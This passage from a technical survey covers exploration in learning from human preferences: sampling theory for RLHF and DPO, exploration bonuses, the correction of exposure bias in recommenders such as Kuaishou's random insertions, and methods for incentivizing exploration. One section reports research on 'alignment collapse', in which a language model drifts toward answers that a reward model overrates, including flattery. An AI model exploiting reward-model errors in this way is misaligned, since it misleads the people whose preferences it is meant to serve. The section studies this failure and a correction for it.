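| 4 | 40% | 4,800 | 42% |

If all 40,000 pairs had come from the starting model, only about 80 would have contained both answers, and the same bad luck would have left the chance at 9%.

Small batches don't work as well. With 100 pairs per round, there is an 82% chance that no pair in the first round contains both answers. If exactly one pair does, a single choice determines the direction of the update, and it is wrong a third of the time.

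Kim and colleagues' theorem uses a coverage coefficient C, which compares how much the features of answers vary under the best policy and under the policy that supplies the data. It takes the worst case over all policies within a distance R of the best one. In the example, the coefficient for the starting model alone is about 250. Once the batch size exceeds a threshold proportional to C, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, reaching an error of ε takes

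$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ comparisons offline,} \qquad \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right) \ \text{ with the current model's answers}$$

where "offline" means that all answers come from the starting model. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is 100 million comparisons offline and 250,000 with the current model's answers.

This result is compatible with the one by Xie and colleagues, because the two make different assumptions:

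| | Xie and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per update | One | A batch above the threshold |
| Possible answers | Two, with the better one exponentially rare | Any finite number, described by known features |
| Best policy | Writes one answer practically every time | Keeps varying its answers in every direction of the feature space |
| Conclusion | Finding the better answer can take exponentially long | With large enough batches, the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds |

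The required batch size also grows as the best policy's answers become less varied. In Xie and colleagues' example, those answers hardly vary, so the theorem would require an extremely large batch. Even for a varied policy, C can grow exponentially with R. The learner still needs enough data to find rare answers, but it avoids multiplying that amount by 1/ε² when it wants more precision.

Both results assume that the comparisons follow the softmax rule with the true rewards. Kim and colleagues note that if another AI model makes the comparisons, the language model will converge to the other model's preferences instead.

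### Bonuses for unfamiliar answers

Instead of waiting for a rare answer, a learner can deliberately make it more likely. The remedy proposed by Xie and colleagues, called XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \ln \pi(\tilde{y}_i)$$

Here the answers ỹ_i come from the starting model, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Training minimises the loss, so this term moves probability away from answers the starting model tends to write and towards ones it rarely writes.

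The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling policy would cover the answers, not on how well the starting model covers them. In the two-answer example, a policy that writes each answer half the time covers both, so the relevant coefficient is at most 2.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a language model with eight billion parameters over three rounds of training. The model scored 27.2 on the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9 when trained the same way without the bonus, but they warn that scores can differ by three or four points between training runs. The current model also wrote both answers in each pair, and according to their theory, exploration can fail in that case. The test is therefore only weak evidence for the method.

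Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the guarantees for XPO and similar methods require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Part of the problem is that these methods may compare new answers with weak ones from the starting model. Suppose two new answers have rewards 5 and 6 higher than a typical old one. They beat the old answer 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and detecting the difference between them at the 5% significance level takes about 2,000 comparisons for each. If people compare the new answers with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 14 comparisons are enough.

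The SE-POPO algorithm regularly replaces the model that writes the second answer with a newer one, so that the comparisons stay close. It also bases its exploration bonus on the predicted chance of winning instead of on the reward. With these two changes, the number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the range of rewards.

Li and colleagues criticise a common theoretical form of the bonus, which favours reward models under which some policy could achieve a high reward after the penalty is subtracted. Adding ten points to every answer's reward increases this bonus without changing the reward model's predictions or the best policy. They prove that with the usual penalty, the bonus has no effect on the resulting policies. With some other penalties, it favours answers that the reference model already writes often, which is the opposite of its purpose.

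Their General Exploratory Bonus corrects this by adjusting the reward according to how often the reference model writes each answer, to encourage rare answers more strongly. The proof does not apply to the XPO term above, which already pushes the model being trained away from the starting model's usual answers. In their experiments, the corrected bonus generally did better than passive exploration and led the model to try more answers that the reference model rarely writes.

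### Choosing which answers to compare

A learner can also explore by choosing the most informative pair from a larger set of answers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues have a language model with nine billion parameters write 16 answers to each prompt. Their reward model has 100 extra output networks that each give a slightly different prediction. The algorithm selects for comparison the two answers on which these predictions disagree most.

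One prompt asks whether a text is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral." But the algorithm can choose only from answers the model writes, and an answer the model writes 0.1% of the time appears in only 1.6% of sets of 16 samples.

The algorithm updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the performance of offline training on 200,000. Part of this gain came from the frequent updates, which did much better than offline training even without the algorithm's method of selecting pairs.

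Asghari and colleagues also project that one million choices with the new method would match a billion offline, a thousandfold gain. They base this on fitting a curve to each method's results and extending the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they had tested. If 20,000 choices with the new method match 200,000 offline, and one million match a billion, the exponent of the new method's curve must be about 2.2 times that of the offline curve. If the ratio were 2 instead, the gain at one million choices would be only about 500-fold.

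A reward model simulated all the human choices in this experiment. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It also evaluated the final answers. Its choices followed the softmax rule exactly, without the anchoring, learning or strategic behaviour that complicate real data. The measured gain therefore shows how quickly the method learns a fixed and complicated reward, but the gain could be different with human feedback.

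### Retraining that leaves errors in place

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* how retraining a reward model can fail to stop the language model from writing answers that the reward model overrates. They call this failure alignment collapse. A reward model's score is the answer's true value plus an error, and training the language model to raise the score can increase either part. By the time new labels have corrected one error, the language model may have moved on to other overrated answers. Unlike a self-confirming belief, each error is contradicted by new evidence, but training can keep leading the language model to new errors.

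They trace it to a missing term in the usual training objective. If the language model took into account how its answers will change the reward model, it would maximise

$$\tilde{r}(y) = r(y) + \langle \bar{g},\, I(y) \rangle$$

The vector I(y) describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if it trained on slightly more of answer y. The vector ḡ describes how the average score of the language model's answers changes with those parameters. Their product, the steering term, predicts how writing y now will affect later scores. Standard training omits this term and uses only r(y).

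For a reward model trained on numerical ratings, the authors approximate the steering term by

$$-\bigl(r(y) - U(y)\bigr)\,\lVert \nabla r(y) \rVert^2$$

where U(y) is the answer's true value and the last factor measures how strongly training on y changes its own score. Suppose one answer has a score of 8 but is worth 5, and another has a score of 6 and is worth 6. Standard training favours the first. If the last factor is 1 for both answers, adding the steering term lowers the first score to 5 and leaves the second at 6.

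Looking ahead like this made Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender more harmful, because the recommender could change people's preferences. Here the true value of an answer is fixed, and accurate labels eventually lower the scores of overrated answers. If labelers consistently overrated flattery, the steering term would not correct that error.

Collapse also depends on how much the reward model can represent. In a simulation with a single best answer, Gauthier and colleagues used a reward model with two layers of 32 units. Standard training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while training with the steering term reached it. Widening each layer to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse in standard training. Keeping all past data instead of the latest 50 examples also brought standard training close to the best answer, but keeping 500 examples did not reliably help.

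They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In every round the model wrote eight short answers, and the algorithm trained it on the one with the best score. One version calculated the steering term from the true preferences. Another estimated it from how the reward model's predictions changed between updates. A separate language model then judged the three trained models' answers to 817 questions designed to test truthfulness:

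| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True steering correction vs standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated correction vs standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| True correction vs estimated correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first version had an unfair advantage because, unlike standard training, it used the true preferences to choose among the eight answers. The estimated correction is the fairer test, and its advantage is small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 that would be 0.057 in a two-sided test.

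The "true preferences" were also artificial. They came from a frozen copy of the language model, which ranked more predictable answers higher, whereas the judge assessed truthfulness. The win rates therefore don't directly show whether the correction kept the model closer to the preferences it was trained on. They also don't show a collapse, because the test compared only the final models with each other.

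### When the sampled answers determine the ranking

So far every answer has had a fixed reward. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, drop this assumption and analyse identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that works directly with the chances of winning. In the formula for the best policy, it replaces the reward of answer i with

$$w_i = \sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}$$

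where P_ij is the chance that people prefer i to j, and μ_j is the chance that the sampling policy supplies j. An answer's score is thus its average chance of beating the sampled answers, so it depends on which answers those are.

Suppose people prefer answer A to B and A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A beats both other answers, but if all three are equally common in the data, B's average win rate against answers drawn from the data is 63% and A's is 51%, because B beats C so often. If C makes up only 2% of the data and A and B share the rest equally, A averages 50.5% and B 50.3%, so A ranks first. Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling policy guarantees that such an overall winner ranks first. For any given set of preferences with an overall winner, some sampling policy puts it first, but choosing that policy requires already knowing something about the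 preferences.

If choices follow the softmax rule, sampling affects the gaps between the scores but not their order. Under certain conditions, sampling good answers more often widens these gaps and makes the trained model's answers less varied.

This effect can build up if developers also replace the reference model with the latest model after each round. Kim and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same, K rounds multiply each answer's original probability by e^(Kr/λ), up to a common factor. Suppose two answers start equally likely, their rewards differ by 1 and λ = 1. The model writes the better one 73% of the time after one round and 99.3% after five, although people still prefer it only 73% of the time. By then 1.3% of pairs contain both answers, compared with half at the start. This buildup doesn't occur in the setting of the coverage theorem, where the reference model is always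 the original one.

Most people in a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each person's own ranking is consistent, so no answer wins overall. If the model mostly writes A, comparisons with A favour C. Once it mostly writes C, they favour B, and once it mostly writes B, they favour A again. Chen, He and colleagues prove that training can oscillate like this forever if updates are large and the data comes mostly from the current model. They also give ranges of settings for which training is guaranteed to converge. When preferences are consistently ordered, the settings that cause oscillation can instead drive the model towards a single answer.

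## Collecting data that makes preferences identifiable

If a learner's own choices have left gaps in its data, collecting more data in the same way won't fill them. The most direct way to fill them is to choose some of what people see at random.

### Correcting for unequal exposure

Suppose a service has two groups of 500 users each. In the first group 80% like a film, and in the second 20% do, so half of all users like it. The service shows the film to each user with probability 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. On average, 450 people in the first group see it and 360 of them like it, while 50 people in the second group see it and 10 like it. The raw average among viewers is 370/500, or 0.74.

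The service can correct this error because it set the exposure probabilities itself. If person i had probability p_i of seeing the film and gave the response y_i, the corrected average over all N users is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \text{ who saw it}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Each person enters the sum with probability p_i, and her response y_i then counts 1/p_i times, so she contributes y_i on average. In the example, 360/0.9 + 10/0.1 gives 500 likes among 1,000 users, so the corrected average is 0.5.

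This is inverse propensity weighting, the same correction that recovers true purchase numbers when a site displays only some people's decisions. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recommender systems and showed that it can reverse which of two predictors looks more accurate. The experiment used partly simulated film ratings, so every user's rating of every film was known, and revealed about 5% of them in a realistic pattern. One predictor wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star ratings, and the other did so for the same number of four-star ratings. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the errors measured on the revealed ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, because people rarely rate films they would give one star. Weighting recovered the true values almost exactly.

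### Groups that never see the film

The formula requires coverage, meaning that every p_i must be above zero. If the service never shows the film to the second group, it learns only that 80% of the first group like it. The share of all users who like it could be anything from 0.4, if nobody in the second group does, to 0.9, if everyone does. More data from the first group won't narrow this range.

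The formula gives no warning either. It returns 0.4, as if the whole second group disliked the film. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, returns 0.8, as if the two groups had the same taste.

The range may still be enough for a decision. If 35% of all users like a rival film, the first film is better whatever the second group thinks. If 60% like the rival, either film could be better. Choosing the first film then risks a loss of up to 0.2 and choosing the rival risks up to 0.3, so a service that minimises its largest possible loss would pick the first.

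A very small exposure probability satisfies the formula but makes its results unreliable. The table shows what happens if the first group's probability stays at 0.9 and the second group's gets smaller:

| Chance that a person in the second group sees the film | Standard error of the corrected average | Effect of a single like from that group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | +0.1 |
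| 0.001 | 0.32 | +1 |

In the last row, usually nobody in the second group sees the film and the estimate is about 0.4. If one person sees it and likes it, the estimate rises to about 1.4, even though the share of users who like a film can't exceed 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents impossible values and often reduces the fluctuations, but introduces a small bias.

Weighting also depends on accurate probabilities, which the service has to estimate when users choose for themselves what to watch. If it can't tell the two groups apart and sees only that half of all users watched the film, it would give everyone a probability of 0.5, and the corrected average would be 0.74 again. This is the problem of private taste, which weighting doesn't solve if taste affects who watches. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), a survey, describes checking estimated probabilities as an open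 problem, because researchers can judge them only indirectly, by whether recommendations improve.

### Random videos in a real feed

Some platforms have collected random exposures on purpose. Early datasets were small; in one, 290 people each rated 16 randomly chosen coats. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger one from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. From 22 April to 8 May 2022, each time the app made a list of recommendations, it replaced, with a fixed probability, one randomly chosen video in the list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Users didn't know about the replacements. The dataset contains 1,186,059 of these insertions for 27,285 users, with 12 kinds of response, including likes and viewing time.

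The company keeps the intervention probability secret. Researchers can still compare the inserted videos without weights, because the app drew each one with the same probability. But the dataset leaves out users who saw fewer than ten random videos, so it represents frequent users better than occasional ones.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used KuaiRand to measure how much an ordinary feed distorts average responses. They compared data from the normal feed with data from videos the app had inserted at random, using the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos in both. People watched 33.6% of a video on average in the normal feed, but only 13.3% when videos were inserted at random. Nearly three quarters of the gap came from different responses to the same video, and the rest from the feed showing some videos more often than others. The ranking of video categories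 changed less, with seven of the top ten the same in both.

A small random sample can correct a much larger ordinary one. The researchers measured the gap between the ordinary and random averages for each category over the first nine days, then subtracted it from the ordinary averages for the following eight days. The average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025. Subtracting a single overall gap instead left an error of 0.053. The test covers only those eight later days, and the correction would fail if the gaps changed.

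In a simulation, they also found that weighting can do badly even when the probabilities are known exactly. When the feed hardly ever showed certain videos to certain users, 60,000 weighted responses were only as informative as about 3,200 equally weighted ones. Subtracting each user's average, although biased, then gave more accurate estimates of how categories differ than weighting did.

Random insertions also let researchers test weighting with estimated probabilities. In *ConAlign*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored recommenders by how often they ranked a video the user had responded to above one she had not. Guessing would score 0.5. On KuaiRand's random insertions, a standard recommender scored 0.562, and the same recommender with estimated weights scored 0.542. Their own system, which learned directly from some of the random data, scored 0.637.

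Kuaishou now uses this system with a small, permanent stream of random insertions. One model learns from the ordinary feed and another from the random stream, and the second draws on the first where the first is more accurate. In a live test on 10% of users, completed videos rose by 0.28% and daily users by 0.07%. These gains are statistically significant but small, and they measure engagement, so they don't show how well the system has learned what people value.

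Companies can also randomise how they present an item. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of tests that showed readers different headlines for the same article. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained a language model with eight billion parameters on the resulting clicks. It then picked the headline with more clicks in 86.5% of 2,892 new pairs. The same model without this training, when asked which headline it would click, was right 53.7% of the time. It preferred headlines with a question mark, but the random tests showed that readers clicked these less often. The data cover only Upworthy's readers between 2013 and 2015.

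### Persuading people to explore

In Kuaishou's most used layout, an inserted video starts playing by itself. A film service can only recommend an unfamiliar film, and people have little reason to try it for the sake of later users. But the service has data on everyone's reactions. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) explains that people who know this have a reason to follow its recommendations, even if doing so sometimes means exploring.

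In *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) work out how best to use this advantage when there are two options with fixed but unknown values. Suppose film A's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1, and film B's anywhere between 0 and 1. Each film is worth the same to everyone. People arrive one at a time, know their place in line, and see only what the service tells them. The first person picks A because its average value is higher (0.6 against 0.5), and the service learns A's value.

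If the service never told anyone anything, everyone would pick A. If it told everyone everything, the second person would try B only if A had turned out to be worth less than B's average of 0.5, which happens 37.5% of the time. Otherwise nobody would ever try B. Overall, the crowd would settle on the worse film about 16% of the time. The service can do better by giving only recommendations:

1. It recommends B to the second person whenever A is worth less than 0.8. All she can conclude is that A is worth between 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.5 on average, so she has no reason to refuse. She tries B 75% of the time.
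2. If A is worth more than 0.8, the service recommends B to the third person. It also recommends B to her if the second person tried it and found it better than A. She doesn't know which case she is in. Counting both, following the advice brings her an expected gain of 0.105 and an expected loss of 0.100, so she follows it.
3. From the fourth person on, everyone gets the better film.

Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy always uses thresholds like these, and that the number of people who pick the worse option stays below a fixed limit however many people arrive. But nobody would follow advice to try B first if everyone knew that A was worth at least 0.5, because A would then be at least as good as B's average whatever the first person had found.

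The policy requires people to know how the service chooses recommendations, trust the service to follow the policy, and reason correctly about what each recommendation implies. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) replaces recommendations with real ratings. Each person sees the choices and ratings of some earlier people. The service decides which people before any ratings come in, so it can't pick ratings that favour one film. Anyone who sees a person's rating also sees everything that person saw. Together, these rules let people take the ratings at face value.

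In the simplest design, the service divides early users into many small focus groups, and each person sees only earlier ratings from their own group. Because the first ratings differ at random, some groups try films that others abandon. Everyone who comes later sees all the ratings. The service fixes the amount of exploration in advance, even if one film is obviously better, so regret grows roughly as T^(2/3).

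Adding an intermediate level of users, each of whom sees the results of several focus groups, makes the amount of exploration depend on how close the films are. If one film is much better, all these users see that and choose it. If two films are close, chance makes each look better in some of the groups, so people keep trying both. With two films, regret falls to about T^(4/7). With more levels, it falls to roughly √T or 1/Δ, whichever is smaller, where Δ is the gap between the best two films. For a fixed number of films, this matches the best bandit algorithms up to logarithmic factors. For a million people, ignoring constants and those factors, the worst-case bound is 10,000 without the intermediate level, about 2,700 with it, and 1,000 with more levels.

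Immorlica and colleagues don't assume that people apply Bayes' rule, but they do make another strong assumption. Once someone has seen enough ratings of a film, her estimate must lie within 1/(16√n) of the average rating, where n is the number of ratings. After 100 ratings that is about 0.006, so a person who treats an average of 0.60 as 0.62 breaks the assumption. The focus groups also have to be independent. If everyone can see what a few early celebrities chose, they may all copy them and choose the worse film.

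### Learning from people who ignore advice

Unlike these methods, *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) doesn't need ratings of how people's choices turned out. Its learner uses only its own recommendations and what people did, and it learns from experts who have information it lacks.

Their example is a navigation app. The advantage of route 1 over route 2 is xθ + z. Here x describes the trip and is known to everyone, θ is what only local drivers know about which roads are dangerous, and z is the effect of traffic, which only the app measures. If a driver refuses a route that the app's data show is clear, the app can infer that something is wrong with the road, without waiting for an accident.

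Good advice stops producing this information. Suppose θ is 0.2, the app's estimate is 0.3, x is 1 and z follows a standard normal distribution. The app recommends route 1 whenever z is above −0.3. A driver who gets this recommendation expects z to be about 0.62, so she would follow it for any θ above −0.62. When she follows it, the app learns only that θ is at least −0.62, which its earlier data probably already showed.

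Now suppose the app can also display "no clear favourite", which it does when its estimates for the two routes are almost equal. The driver can then infer that z is close to −0.3. She calculates 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and takes route 2. A driver with a θ above 0.3 would have taken route 1, so her choice shows that the app's estimate of θ is too high. If that estimate was in the middle of the remaining range of possible values, her choice rules out about half of them.

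Let w be the width of that range. With plain recommendations, the chance that a driver's choice narrows it is at most e^(−C/w) once w is small, where C is a constant. If C were 1, this limit would be one in 22,000 for a w of 0.1 and one in 485 million for a w of 0.05. Learning practically stops, and total regret grows almost in proportion to T. With the third message, the chance of a substantial narrowing is proportional to w, so halving w only halves that chance.

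This is enough to keep total regret below a fixed limit, however many drivers there are. The average loss per driver is proportional to w², and it takes about 1/w drivers to narrow the range by a fixed fraction, so the total loss at each stage is proportional to w. These losses shrink geometrically from one stage to the next. In one simulation, adding the third message reduced the total loss by 99%.

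All drivers in this model share the same θ, know it exactly and understand how the app chooses its messages. Tastes in films differ, so a film service would have to learn a separate θ for each user from far fewer choices, and users may not know their own taste. The service could still tell a user when it has little reason to recommend one film over another, because she would then gain little by following its advice and would probably rely on her own taste.

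### The price of exploration

In a standard bandit problem, a learner can't avoid paying for exploration. The chance that a better film looks worse after n trials shrinks exponentially with n, but the cost of wrongly dropping it grows with the number of people still to come. With T people, the chance has to be about 1/T, which takes a number of trials proportional to log T. For K options, the best possible regret is, up to a constant, about

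$$\frac{K}{\Delta}\log T$$

For two films that people like with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, this loss is about 140 likes over a million rounds and 210 over a billion. A greedy service would lose more than 40,000 likes on average over the first million rounds. Where people's tastes vary enough, some of this exploration happens without losing likes, because enthusiasts choose neglected films anyway. In Komiyama and Noda's app, the loss can grow more slowly than log T because users already know what the app needs to learn.

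A permanent random stream loses more viewing in the long run. If an app made 1% of its feed random, and people watched 20 percentage points less of those videos, as in KuaiRand, it would lose the equivalent of 2,000 fully watched videos for every million shown. Regret would therefore grow linearly, though at a low rate. In return, the app would keep learning about new videos and changing tastes, which an algorithm that has nearly stopped exploring would detect late.

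Regret adds up everyone's losses, so it doesn't show who bears them. Members of a small group each lose more, because the number of reactions needed for a given precision hardly depends on the group's size. Collecting a hundred reactions takes one person in ten from a group of 1,000, but only one in 10,000 from a group of a million. Early users also tend to bear more of the losses. Komiyama and Noda describe a policy that deliberately gives the first users less helpful advice so that their choices reveal more. Its regret grows only with log T, but they warn that users may leave if they notice that the app is using them to collect data.

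Kremer and colleagues report that a founder of the navigation app Waze admitted the app sometimes sends drivers down a road because it has no information about that road, which may add a few minutes to their trip. In another of their examples, where the stakes are higher, an Israeli court ordered the government to publish the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The differences were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly took their children abroad, and transplants in Israel almost stopped. Keeping the results secret would have produced more data, but it would have denied parents information about a decision that could lead to their child's death.

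A service can sometimes explore openly. Immorlica and colleagues' service can publish in advance whose ratings each person will see. People in the focus groups still choose with less information than the service has, but they can know this. KuaiRand's users had no chance to know about the exploration, although a dull video does them little harm.

### Errors that random exposure leaves in place

Randomising what people see does not randomise what they choose to watch, so private taste can still bias the ratings. It also doesn't establish what a response means. Upworthy's tests measured very precisely which headline got more clicks, but Jung and An note that readers may dislike clickbait and still click on it. Strategic skipping and the influence of displayed ratings also affect responses to randomly chosen films. The service could randomise the displayed ratings too, or observe choices in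 several environments, but both methods require a model of human behaviour to infer latent reward from responses.

Even when an app shows a video at random, the viewer's taste may already reflect earlier recommendations. To learn how a different feed changes people's tastes, the app's developers would have to give randomly chosen groups different feeds for months, and even then they would learn only the average effect.
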